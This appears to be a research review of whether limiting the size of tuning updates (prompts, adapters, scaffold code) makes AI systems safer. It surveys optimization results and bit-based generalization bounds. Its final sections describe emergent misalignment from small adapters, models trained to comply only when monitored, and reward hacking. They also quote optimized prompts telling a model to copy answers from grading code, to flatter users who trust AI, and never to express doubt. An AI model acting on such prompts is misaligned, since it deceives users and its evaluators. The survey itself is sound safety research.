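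Training on the final score also changed the information that modules passed to each other. In the HoVer pipeline, one module takes notes and another uses them to write search queries, but the grader scored only the articles found. In one example, the untuned and prompt-optimized pipelines both noted as fact that a field was named after the football player Eli Manning, though no retrieved article had confirmed it. After GRPO, the pipeline instead noted that the search results did not mention such a field, which made it clearer what the queries should look for.

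*OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) tunes a wider range of settings: prompts, weights, which model handles a step, and numerical settings such as how many documents to retrieve. Running a whole pipeline to test every change takes a lot of compute, so OPTIMAS trains a small language model to predict which of two outputs from a component will lead to a better final result. It then tunes each component to produce outputs that this model scores highly. After each update, it runs the full pipeline on a small validation set and keeps the update only if the pipeline's score rises.

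| System | Untuned | Prompts only (DSPy) | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | 57.5 | 60.3 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| HotpotQA | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Programming | 36.7 | 33.8 | 38.9 |

DSPy's prompt optimization did well on HotpotQA but lowered the score on two systems. Optimas tunes more than prompts, but it also searches differently, so not all of its advantage comes from the additional tuning.

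The medical system suggests that some large gains need neither long prompts nor weight training. Another method that only chose the model for each step reached 67.9, achieving 90% of Optimas's gain. Choosing among eight models for each of three steps, for example, takes nine bits. A limit measured in bits would easily permit this choice, even though a rule that allowed only prompt changes would forbid it.

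### Alternating between prompts and weights

Ziems and colleagues finished optimizing the prompts before training the weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between the two. Before every six steps of reinforcement learning, GEPA revises a set of four or eight prompts to suit the model's current weights. The training program divides its attempts at each problem equally among these prompts and compares all the attempts as one group, so training favours whichever combination of prompt and response scores best.

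Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B. In CodeIO, the model predicts the output of a Python function. In HoVer-hard, it writes one follow-up search query to find the articles that a first search missed. Both tasks are closer to single model calls than to long pipelines, but they allow a direct comparison between tuning prompts and tuning weights.

| | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 22.8% | 2.6% |
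| Prompts only | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Weights only | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| Prompts first, then weights | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| Alternating | 43.7% | 22.9% |

Tuning only the prompts performed far worse than training the weights on both tasks. On a set of mathematics problems, almost all of the gain from the alternating method also came from training the weights. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that this was because they used a different base model for these problems, one that was worse at following instructions.

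Optimizing the prompts once before training gave no lasting benefit, unlike in the experiments by Ziems and colleagues. Tiwari and colleagues argue that with enough training, the weights learn whatever the fixed prompt contained. Ziems and colleagues may have trained too briefly for that, or their adapters may have learned too slowly, so the benefit of starting with a good prompt remained at the end of training.

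To estimate how high each method could score with more training, Tiwari and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to its scores and took the level where the curve flattens as its ceiling. The estimated ceilings were higher for the alternating method than for training weights alone, at 47.4% versus 43.0% on CodeIO, 49.2% versus 46.4% on mathematics, and 25.0% versus 17.3% on HoVer-hard. The 17.3% estimate is doubtful, because weight training had already reached 19.7% at its best checkpoint. Comparing best checkpoints instead of ceilings reduces the alternating method's lead on HoVer-hard from 7.7 points to 3.2. With Qwen3-32B on the same task, the best checkpoints scored 22.3% for the alternating method and 21.0% for weights alone.

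The alternating method's advantage is especially large when the untuned model almost never succeeds. On an artificial task of finding a path through a graph, ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress for about 250 steps. The alternating method began to improve after about 50, because GEPA could use written feedback on where failed paths went wrong. With the resulting prompts, the model solved only a few problems, but those successes were enough for reinforcement learning to start improving the weights.

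At equal scores, the alternating method had up to 70% less KL divergence from the base model than weight training alone, except on mathematics, where there was no difference. KL divergence here measures how much the changes to the weights altered the model's output probabilities. The new prompts also change the system's behaviour, so a low KL divergence does not mean that the whole system still behaves much as it did before tuning.

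The prompts and weights came to depend on each other, so their contributions cannot be measured separately and added up. On CodeIO, the model trained with the alternating method scored 43.1% with its own prompt but only 25.1% without it, not much better than the untuned model. On HoVer-hard, replacing the trained model's prompt with one optimized for the untuned model reduced its score from 21.2% to 17.9%.

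Staying closer to the base weights did help the model learn another task later. After ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model failed to learn HoVer-hard in 400 more training steps, whereas after the alternating method it learned the task almost as well as the untuned model did.

### Editing the scaffold

Some changes to a pipeline require new code, for example to add a step, store notes between calls or shorten a long log before the model reads it. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent make such changes. The agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, reads the code, scores and full logs of all earlier scaffolds, then writes a new one. A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds, each a single Python file.

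On three text classification datasets, the best scaffold found by Meta-Harness averaged 48.6% test accuracy, compared with 27.4% for the model without examples. ACE, a hand-designed scaffold that accumulates written lessons from past examples, averaged 40.9%, and putting all the examples in the prompt averaged 40.8%. On nine datasets not used in the search, the Meta-Harness scaffold averaged 73.1%, ACE 70.2% and the model without examples 67.0%.

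Lee and colleagues also report a large advantage over GEPA, 56.7% to 40.2%, but only on the examples used for the search. They describe the entries in this comparison as scaffolds that each optimizer proposed, so GEPA was probably editing code as well. When they gave their own coding agent only the earlier code and scores, without the logs, its best scaffold reached 41.3%. The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from access to the logs rather than from the freedom to edit code.

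In another experiment, the agent wrote code that looked up similar problems in a collection of at least 500,000 solved ones. On 200 new olympiad-level problems, the code raised the average accuracy of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%. A standard search method that retrieved five solutions per problem reached 38.1%, a gain of 4.0 percentage points compared with 4.7 for the agent's code.

#### Results on unseen tasks

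In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested whether improvements carry over to new tasks. They tuned a GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents work through a computer's command line, and then tested it on 10 more. Each optimizer could make 200 runs, and the agent attempted each test task twice. The last column shows the totals for all 22 tasks minus the results for the first 12.

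| Method | Successes on tuning tasks (of 24) | Successes on unseen tasks (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 15 | 10 |
| GEPA, prompts only | 17 | 7 |
| Meta-Harness, code | 16 | 14 |
| RELAI-VCL, prompts and code | 19 | 13 |

GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, and much of the new text was named lessons about particular tuning tasks. Meta-Harness made general repairs, such as better detection of when a command has finished. RELAI-VCL, which Wang and colleagues' own company developed, rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve.

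The samples are small, and GEPA's loss on the unseen tasks is only three attempts. A version of GEPA that could edit code never produced a working candidate, so permission to edit code was not enough for success either. After a second round of tuning on all 22 tasks, GEPA's successes rose from 24 of 44 to 32, while Meta-Harness's fell from 30 to 26. GEPA's prompt had by then reached 195 lines. No unseen tasks remained, so GEPA's recovery may again reflect lessons about individual tasks. A limit on prompt length might have done little harm here, or even helped, by leaving less room for such lessons.

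*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that uses separate tasks for the final score. The researchers gave coding agents deliberately simple scaffolds to improve and let them mix prompt and code edits freely. The last column below shows the average of three runs with Claude Opus 5 as the optimizer, and the column before it shows the best of five existing scaffolds, used unchanged.

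| Task | Starting scaffold | Best existing scaffold | After optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (business documents) | 34% | 73% | 76% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 46% | 70% | 76% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24% | 61% | 45% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 0% | 51% | 41% |

The gains are large because the starting scaffolds were weak, and GAIA's did not work at all. The optimized scaffolds beat the best existing ones by three and six points on two tasks and scored lower on the other two. Freezing the code would therefore sacrifice much less of the gain if engineers had already written a good scaffold. Larger edits tended to come with larger gains, and the improved scaffolds kept only part of their gain when run with a different model.

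Some scaffold edits also raise accuracy by using more computation. In one run on OfficeQA, the optimizer made the agent research each question several times in parallel and merge the answers, testing up to six attempts per question. Changing one number in the code can thus multiply the computation used for each answer.

#### Reliability or new abilities

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2026) applied the pass@k test to scaffolds optimized by Meta-Harness. On LawBench, where GPT-OSS-20B predicts criminal charges from case descriptions, the new scaffold raised first-attempt accuracy by 25.1 points, but it raised the share of cases solved at least once in 64 attempts by only 3 points. The new scaffold solved 49 of the 53 cases that the original could solve, plus 7 others. As with reinforcement learning, most of the benefit came from succeeding more often on tasks the system could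 already solve.

Pipelines that can search or act leave more room for tuning to expand what the system can solve. In one HotpotQA example, the original scaffold used the question itself as its second search query and never found the article naming a film's producer in 128 attempts. The new scaffold searched for the film and found the article in 125 of 128. On hard AppWorld tasks, new scaffolds raised the share solved within 128 attempts from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. It is unclear whether these gains required new code, since GEPA's optimized prompt for a similar HotpotQA pipeline also explained what the second search was for.

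On hard tasks, though, none of the selected scaffolds beat the original code with a larger model on HotpotQA or with longer reasoning on AppWorld. This held at every number of attempts that Kim and colleagues tested.

### What each cap would cost

The table shows the retained gain calculated from these studies' scores. The reference in each row is the wider form of tuning instead of full fine-tuning.

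| Allowed changes | Reference | Source and tasks | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Rank-16 adapter | Ziems and colleagues, three pipelines | 76% |
| Prompts | Prompts and rank-16 adapter | Same | 52% |
| Rank-16 adapter | Prompts and rank-16 adapter | Same | 69% |
| Prompts | Weights | Tiwari and colleagues, CodeIO and HoVer-hard | 40% and 44% |
| Weights | Prompts and weights, alternating | Same | 89% and 84% |
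| Prompts | Prompts, weights, model choice and settings | Wu and colleagues, five systems | 67%, 24%, 7% and two below zero |
| Written lessons (ACE) | Scaffold code | Lee and colleagues, three datasets used in the search and nine unseen | 64% and 52% |

Limiting tuning to prompts would have given up between a quarter and three fifths of the gain from weight training in these experiments. That is a larger loss than GEPA outperforming GRPO suggested. The negative results in the comparison with Optimas are partly due to failures of DSPy's search, so they overstate the loss from the limit itself.

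In the one study that clearly tested it, tuning only a small adapter would have lost about a third of the gain from tuning the adapter and prompts together. That loss came from leaving the prompts alone, so a developer could avoid it by also allowing a page of instructions. The loss from limiting the adapter's size is much less certain. Ziems and colleagues used a single rank, and the main evidence on full fine-tuning in a pipeline is the HoVer experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, in which GEPA beat GRPO whether GRPO trained an adapter or all the weights. None of these experiments involved increasing an adapter's rank step by step in a pipeline to find where performance levels off.

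Forbidding code changes would have removed a third to a half of the gain in text classification, and much less where a standard component or an existing scaffold already worked well. On the terminal tasks, the prompt-only agent did worse than the untuned one, so the retained gain is negative, but the two differed by only a few attempts, which is too few to support a general estimate.

The three kinds of tuning may also substitute for one another, and their combined effect is largely unmeasured. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains an 8-billion-weight model to edit its scaffold as well as solve tasks, and reports results comparable with Meta-Harness on text classification. An experiment to measure how much performance a cap loses would need to tune prompts, adapters and code separately and together, using the same pipeline and feedback, and vary the size of each change. It would also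 need longer tasks, because the safety argument for a cap is strongest for agents that act over long periods, and the weight-training comparisons here mostly involve questions that a pipeline answers in a few calls.

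## What a limit on tuned parameters measures and what it misses

A general cap would have to cover prompts, adapters and choices between models, which are measured in different units. Bits can serve as a common unit, with the size of a change being the number of yes-or-no answers needed to specify it to someone who already has the base model. Counting bits also leads to a mathematical guarantee that a small update cannot overfit much, but the guarantee applies only to the score that tuning maximizes. The count leaves out several things that affect what tuning can do.

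### Prompts and adapters on one scale

| Change | Counting rule | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 13 trained numbers | 16 bits each | 208 |
| 1,000-token prompt in fluent English | 2 bits per token (assumed) | 2,000 |
| 1,000-token prompt, any tokens | log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2 bits per token | 17,200 |
| Rank-1 adapter with 3 million numbers | 16 bits each | 48 million |

The third row gives the maximum number of bits for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Fluent text takes fewer bits because it is partly predictable. If a language model gives a token probability p, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for it, so a token with a probability of 1/4 takes two bits.

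Two bits per token may be too low an estimate for short prompts. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to calculate the probabilities of prompts for detecting hate speech. "Does this input contain hate speech?" took about 57 bits to encode, or 39 if the model first read a sentence about the task, which is between five and eight bits per token. A more detailed prompt of 30 words took about 120 bits, or four per word. At four bits per token, a 1,000-token prompt would hold 4,000 bits.

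A page of instructions can hold more information than 13 trained numbers, so limiting a developer to prompts is not necessarily stricter than limiting them to 13 parameters. Even the smallest ordinary adapter can hold far more than either, whether it stores 16 bits per parameter or only about the two that Tan and colleagues measured.

The same change to a model can also look small as text and large as weights. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) ran a small Google model with and without an instruction, measured the difference inside each layer, and calculated a fixed change to the weights that best reproduced it. On adding or multiplying a list of numbers, the original model scored 100% with the instruction, and the altered model scored 100% without it. On recalling capital cities, accuracy was 79.0% with the instruction but only 47.6% with the altered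 weights. The instruction is only a few words long, but the calculation can change every entry of a large matrix in each layer, so counting changed weights would greatly overstate how much information went into the change.

None of these counts includes the base model. Aghajanyan and colleagues made this explicit in 2020 by interpreting intrinsic dimension as the length of a task's description for someone who already has the pretrained weights and the random seed. The same 208 bits can therefore do more in a stronger model.

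### Why a short description cannot overfit much

Suppose a tuned system scores 90% on the problems used to tune it. It may score lower on new problems from the same source, because tuning may have fit chance features of the original problems. The number of bits tuned limits the size of this drop.

Fix a way of encoding changes in k bits before looking at the data. There are then at most 2ᵏ possible tuned systems. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that the chance of its score on n random problems exceeding its true score by more than ε is at most

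exp(−2nε²)

The chance that this happens to at least one of the 2ᵏ systems is at most 2ᵏ times as large. Setting that product equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

gap ≤ √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all 2ᵏ systems at once, so it holds for whichever one the tuning process picks, however it searches. The table uses δ = 0.05, and its middle column assumes 7,500 problems, the size of GSM8K's training set.

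| Bits | Largest gap with 7,500 problems | Problems needed for a gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 208 | 0.10 | 7,400 |
| 2,000 | 0.30 | 69,000 |
| 17,200 | 0.89 | 600,000 |
| 48 million | No useful limit | 1.7 billion |

If a model with 13 trained numbers scored 91% on those 7,500 problems, it would score at least 81% on new ones. For the rank-1 adapter, the formula gives a maximum gap of 47 between the two scores, which rules nothing out because scores only run from 0 to 1. Such an adapter may still generalize well in practice, but we can't conclude that from this argument.

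The same reasoning works for prompts. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) first derives an error bound by counting every possible string of tokens, then tightens it by using a language model to give likelier prompts shorter descriptions. According to Madras and colleagues, the tighter bound came within a few percentage points of the true error when data was plentiful.

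The bounds are loose when there is little data. Using at most 160 examples, Madras and colleagues obtained an upper limit of 47% on the error of a prompt whose test error was 11%. Their figure seems to omit a factor of two from their formula, and including it would raise the limit to 61%. Favouring short descriptions may still have helped. The prompt they optimized only for accuracy made errors on 8.7% of the training examples and 14.1% of the test examples. The prompt they found by minimizing the bound, "Is this hate speech?", made errors on 13.1% of the training examples and 11.2% of the test examples.

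### Bounds for reinforcement learning

In July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), obtained useful bounds for a 4-billion-weight model, Qwen3.5-4B. They tuned it separately for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, in three stages:

1. They trained a rank-64 adapter with reinforcement learning. This version of the model became the teacher.
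2. They trained a much smaller TinyLoRA adapter to imitate it. The student model wrote its own solutions, and the teacher's probabilities provided feedback on every token. The student had 16 trained numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in total.
3. They rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the result.

The finished adapters took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. The bound is a more elaborate version of the one above:

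true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√s) × √((k ln 2 + 2 ln k + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

Here s is the number of attempts at each problem, which matters because the model samples its answers at random. The term 2 ln k allows the description's length to vary instead of being fixed in advance. Zhu and colleagues also subtract a couple of points because they scored only a random sample of 4,096 training problems.

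The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. On database queries, the base model was right only about 5% of the time. The grader accepted only answers in a fixed format, so some of the gain on that task may come from better formatting. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' total accuracy, but these percentages don't measure how much of the teachers' gain over the base model they kept.

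These bounds depend on very large datasets of 438,908 to 2.5 million problems. The mathematics adapter's 7,726 bits, with 456,285 problems, give a total penalty of about 11 points. With GSM8K's 7,500 problems, the main term of the penalty alone would be 67 points. An ordinary rank-1 adapter on the same model gave no useful bound even with the large datasets.

The first stage weakens any safety argument based on this result. Zhu and colleagues distinguish "capacity used during search" from "capacity charged to the bound". Their teacher could explore with tens of thousands of times as much capacity as the student, and training the student directly with reinforcement learning gave bounds 15% lower on average. A cap on the finished update would therefore still let developers find a strategy with a large adapter and copy it into a small one. To limit discovery, the cap would have to apply to every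 model used in training.

### What the bound says about the metric

The bound limits the gap between the measured score and the future score on the same metric, but not the gap between the metric and what people want. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, and a 208-bit update makes the model use that phrase. The bound then guarantees that the trick will keep working on new problems. In the safety argument, the main concern is strategies like this, which score well during tuning and afterwards.

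A developer can also get a reliable score without a cap by testing the finished system on fresh problems. With 7,500 of them, the limit on the gap no longer depends on the size of the update, and it is 1.4 points whether tuning changed 13 numbers or every weight. Using those problems to choose among 1,000 systems raises the limit to only 2.6 points. The description length matters most when a developer has no fresh problems and has to rely on the training score.

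Both guarantees hold only if future problems come from the same source as the measured ones. Zhu and colleagues tested each student on the other three subjects, using new labelled problems. Nine of the twelve guaranteed scores were above the base model's accuracy. The mathematics student did best, with a guaranteed score on general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. The database student's guaranteed score on mathematics was 4 points below the base model's accuracy.

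### Information that enters through selection

Trying several options and keeping the best also puts information into a system. Choosing among n options adds at most log₂ n bits, so picking the best of a million adds at most about 20 bits.

Whether to add these bits to the count depends on what the developer chose. Morris and colleagues used information about the scores when they picked the best of seven learning rates for TinyLoRA, but the 208 bits already cover that choice, because every run ends in some setting of the same 13 numbers. A new random seed changes the directions those numbers control, so the description must include the seed as well. A developer who trains one 16-bit number and keeps the best of a million seeds has used up to 36 bits, 16 for the number and about 20 for the seed. The same applies to choosing which matrices to adapt. Zhu and colleagues fixed their seed, rank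 and adapter placement in advance, so these choices added no bits. They tried ten levels of rounding and added four bits for that choice.

Selection can replace training. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes a method that adds random noise to a model's weights many times, keeps the versions that score best, and combines their answers by vote. The method is competitive with GRPO on large current models, although it trains no parameters. Choosing 10 versions out of 1,000, for example, takes about 78 bits. *Neural Thickets* also finds that useful variations are extremely rare around small models but common around large, well-pretrained ones. Finding a useful variation takes about seven bits of selection if one random change in a hundred helps, and about 30 if one in a billion does.

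The weights may not need to change. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues kept the model frozen and added random biases to its output scores for different tokens. On most reasoning tasks, this matched or beat adding noise to all the weights. They suggest that the gains come from producing varied answers, selecting on validation problems and voting. Voting also uses more computation per answer, which a count of parameters or bits doesn't include.

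These examples show why a cap on trained parameters would need rules about everything else a developer may select. It would also need to limit the precision of each parameter, since a single number with enough digits can encode any amount of information.

### Searching a small space thoroughly

Tuning fewer parameters allows fewer possible systems, but makes it practical to search a larger share of them. If each parameter has ten settings, four parameters give 10,000 combinations, while 3 million parameters give more than any computer could test.

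Kulkarni and colleagues took advantage of this with a method called LlMBO, which replaces GRPO with Bayesian optimization, a way to maximize a function that takes a lot of compute to evaluate. LlMBO first scores a spread of parameter settings, each on 256 training problems. A statistical model then estimates the score of every untried setting and how uncertain that estimate is. LlMBO uses these estimates to choose the next setting, tests it and updates the model. It concentrates its search on a region around the best setting so far. The region grows after successes, shrinks after failures, and eventually moves elsewhere.

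LlMBO's search used about 30% of GRPO's training compute because it only generates and grades answers, without calculating gradients. With four parameters on Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the sampled MATH score by 10.3 points, compared with 6.9 for GRPO. On Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, the two methods performed about equally, and neither gained much. LlMBO's lead on Qwen2.5-7B disappeared with eight parameters. On two Qwen models, it scored an average of 1.6 points below GRPO with 64 parameters, which was within the noise, and 4.7 points below with 256.

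A small search space contains fewer strategies that no designer chose, but a thorough search is more likely to find the ones it does contain. LlMBO can also directly maximize measures that GRPO cannot, such as accuracy when the model always picks its most probable token. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) argues that a single score per candidate is enough to guide a search when few dimensions matter. The stronger search did no obvious harm in the experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues. On the two 7-billion-weight Qwen models where it led, most of its lead carried over to harder competition problems. But they did not test whether it was better at exploiting a faulty grader.

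Four tuned parameters can hold only 64 bits, but that was enough for the search to fit some noise. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had almost nothing to gain, LlMBO chose from about 497 tests of settings, each with a standard error of about three points. With one trained parameter, the estimated gain on the training problems was 0.8 points, and the score on new MATH problems rose by 0.1. With four, the estimated gain was 2.3 points, but the score on new problems fell by 1.0.

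The two methods also differ in how far they move from the base model. GRPO starts from the base model, and its steps mostly cancel out when the rewards provide no consistent direction. LlMBO does not favor the untuned setting. On the same instruct model, the settings it chose were on average 11% of the way to the edge of the permitted range with one parameter and 45% with four. Kulkarni and colleagues estimate that GRPO would drift about 5% of the way if its gradients were pure noise. They suggest returning the base model unless there is strong evidence for a better setting.

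### How far one number can move a model

The number of tuned parameters measures how many ways tuning can change a model, but not how large the changes can be. Suppose a model gives the token that ends its answer a 1% probability at each step, and tuning adjusts only one number, which is added to that token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Setting this number to 10 raises the probability to 99.6%, so almost every answer stops immediately.

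KL divergence measures the size of such a change:

KL = Σ p_tuned × log₂(p_tuned / p_base)

The sum is over all possible next tokens. Here it is about 6.6 bits at each step, and it would be zero if the probabilities had not changed.

A large change can also be useful. When LlMBO trained two numbers on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.5% to 68.8%, with the model always choosing the most probable token. Part of the gain came from stopping the model from repeating itself until it ran out of space. Kulkarni and colleagues note that moving along a single direction can stop this repetition.

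Smaller adapters tend to stay closer to the base model under some conditions. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion weights on GSM8K, using ranks from 4 to 128. KL divergence rose with rank in all three, and was about ten times as high at ranks 64 and above as at ranks 16 and below. Accuracy differed little between ranks.

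The Gemma experiment also compared a rank-16 adapter with full fine-tuning. The adapter's KL divergence from the base model was about a tenth as large throughout training, with or without a penalty for moving away from it. Without the penalty, full fine-tuning's reward collapsed to zero, while the adapter's stayed at nearly 4. In this experiment, restricting the update to low rank restrained the model more than the explicit penalty did.

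Rottman and colleagues explain the pattern with an upper bound on KL divergence that grows with the square root of the rank. But they derive the bound for a single layer making yes-or-no predictions. They also assume that both of the adapter's matrices start random, whereas LoRA normally starts one at zero. In a deep model, later layers can amplify a small change in an earlier one.

The experiments are also preliminary, with one random seed and only 300 training steps. Every run used the same learning rate, although LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning, so some of the adapters may just have learned less. Rottman and colleagues do not report the untuned scores, which would help to settle this. Even if a low rank slows a model's movement away from the base, it does not limit how far the model can move. This fits the heavy forgetting that Shuttleworth and colleagues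 saw in a rank-8 adapter.

A developer could cap KL divergence directly, but this limit could also miss large changes on rare prompts, because KL divergence is normally averaged over many prompts. If tuning changes a model's answer by 50 bits on one prompt in 10,000 and doesn't change the others, the average is only 0.005 bits per answer. A test on ordinary prompts could easily miss the change altogether.

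## Unwanted behaviour that fits in a small update

Researchers have made models broadly misaligned with very small updates, and in one experiment the smallest adapters did the most harm. These results count against the safety argument for capping capacity, which assumes that unwanted strategies need more capacity than wanted ones. Small updates still have some safety advantages, especially when they are written prompts, which people can read and edit.

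### Broad misalignment from small updates

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that a model picks up from narrowly harmful training examples. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time after training on code with hidden security flaws. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a single rank-1 adapter can cause it.

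*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model with adapters of ranks 1 and 32, but found that the effect was sensitive to superficial features of the data. The misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice, and then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

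In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) varied the size of the update. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then collected 800 answers to eight questions unrelated to code.

| What training could change | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 10.4% |
| Rank-8 adapter | 7.4% |
| Rank-32 adapter | 5.1% |
| Rank-64 adapter | 1.3% |
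| All weights | 0.3% |

The last figure is an average over four other training runs, in which rank-32 adapters averaged 3.4%. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix in this model's layers trains about 8 million parameters, compared with 32 billion in full fine-tuning, so the setup with the fewest trainable parameters produced the most misalignment.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that pretraining gave the model a general tendency towards harmful behaviour, including writing insecure code. A small adapter can fit the training data most easily by strengthening that tendency, while a larger update has enough capacity to learn to write insecure code without becoming more harmful in general. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* supports part of this explanation, finding that the broadly misaligned solution is more stable and efficient than the narrow one.

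The trend may not hold generally. It comes from one run per rank, and models with 7 and 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank. Rank-1 adapters also did more harm than rank-64 adapters at other learning rates when both learned the task. But the rank-64 adapters always fitted the training data better, so rank was not the only difference. The size of the update made little difference when the training data was openly harmful. After training on bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers 25.1% of the time with a rank-32 adapter and 22.1% with full fine-tuning.

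Adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it runs can cause misalignment without any change to the weights. Drake and Eberstadt used one such vector, of 5,120 numbers, to raise the share of misaligned answers to 11.5% in an otherwise unmodified Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A random vector of the same length had significantly less effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also describes causing broad misalignment by adding vectors extracted from narrowly tuned models.

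Some harmless behaviours are harder to produce with a small update than harmful ones. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that hallucination, deception and power-seeking were among the easiest behaviours to increase with a single vector, while formatting rules, such as starting every sentence with a vowel, often failed. The argument for a cap depends on the opposite being true, with harmful behaviours harder to produce than harmless ones.

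In all these experiments, though, researchers deliberately supplied harmful examples or chose a harmful direction. The results show that a small update can produce broadly harmful behaviour, but not that tuning for a useful score would lead to it.

### Adapter size and reward hacking

Reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, is closer to the concern about outer optimization. No published experiment appears to vary adapter size and measure reward hacking directly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measures hacking in several models, but it uses full fine-tuning for the smaller ones and rank-128 adapters for the larger ones, so its results cannot separate the effect of adapter size from that of model size.

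The closest evidence is from *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), in which models learned through reinforcement learning to comply only when monitored. The results did not differ noticeably between ranks 8, 16 and 32. Even rank 8 usually means millions of parameters, so the experiment doesn't test a cap of a few hundred.

Strengthening an existing exploit takes very little information. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 56.2% of the model's responses that the grader accepted were wrong before training. After GRPO on only 320 sampled responses, 97.8% of accepted responses were wrong, and the model's accuracy had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. If the grader only accepts or rejects, its verdicts on those samples supply at most 320 bits.

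A cap on update size blocks exploits that depend on many memorized details more effectively than exploits that follow a general rule. Suppose a model could cheat by memorizing an answer key of random eight-digit codes. An update of thirteen 16-bit numbers could hold fewer than eight of these codes, so the model could not cheat this way on thousands of questions. But a general rule, such as "find the answer key and copy from it", takes little room however many questions it works on. General exploits may also do more damage, because they work on new problems too.

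### Exploits in optimized prompts

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested whether optimized prompts pick up exploits and whether a reader can find them. They applied GEPA and reinforcement learning to three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

- Hinted MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions. Half of them contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a piece of grading code, and the model earns the reward by following the hint.
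- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about delusional ideas. Notes on earlier conversations reveal whether each user trusts AI or is sceptical of it. The reward favours agreeing with trusting users and giving sceptical users a sensible answer.
- In Word Chain, the model links two words through common phrases, then has to list reasons why each link might be invalid. The grader reads the whole response, so admitting a flaw can lower the reward.

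GEPA rewrote the system prompt of Qwen3-30B-A3B, while reinforcement learning trained rank-32 adapters on the same model. Both are forms of low-capacity tuning, and both led the model to exploit flawed rewards. Biddulph and Carroll also measured a "true reward" for the behaviour they wanted. The table shows the highest-scoring prompt for each task and uses the grading-code version of Hinted MMLU.

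| Task | What the prompt told the model to do | Flawed reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Choose the answer in the grading code, whatever the facts | 0.90 | 0.38 | 98% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Work out whether the user trusts AI, and never doubt the beliefs of those who do | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | Call every link valid and never express doubt | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

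The researchers helped GEPA find these exploits in most runs. The models that wrote the prompts seemed to avoid suggesting reward hacking, so the researchers told them to look for it. In some runs, including the three in the table, the researchers also showed these models responses from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Adding these responses raised the flawed reward on Word Chain by 0.18. Without either kind of help, only one GEPA run on Targeted Sycophancy and one on Word Chain produced a hacking rate above 60%.

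In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning used 20 to 160 times as many attempts. A prompt optimizer that earns less reward may also miss exploits that reinforcement learning would find, so a harmless-looking prompt does not prove that the reward is sound.

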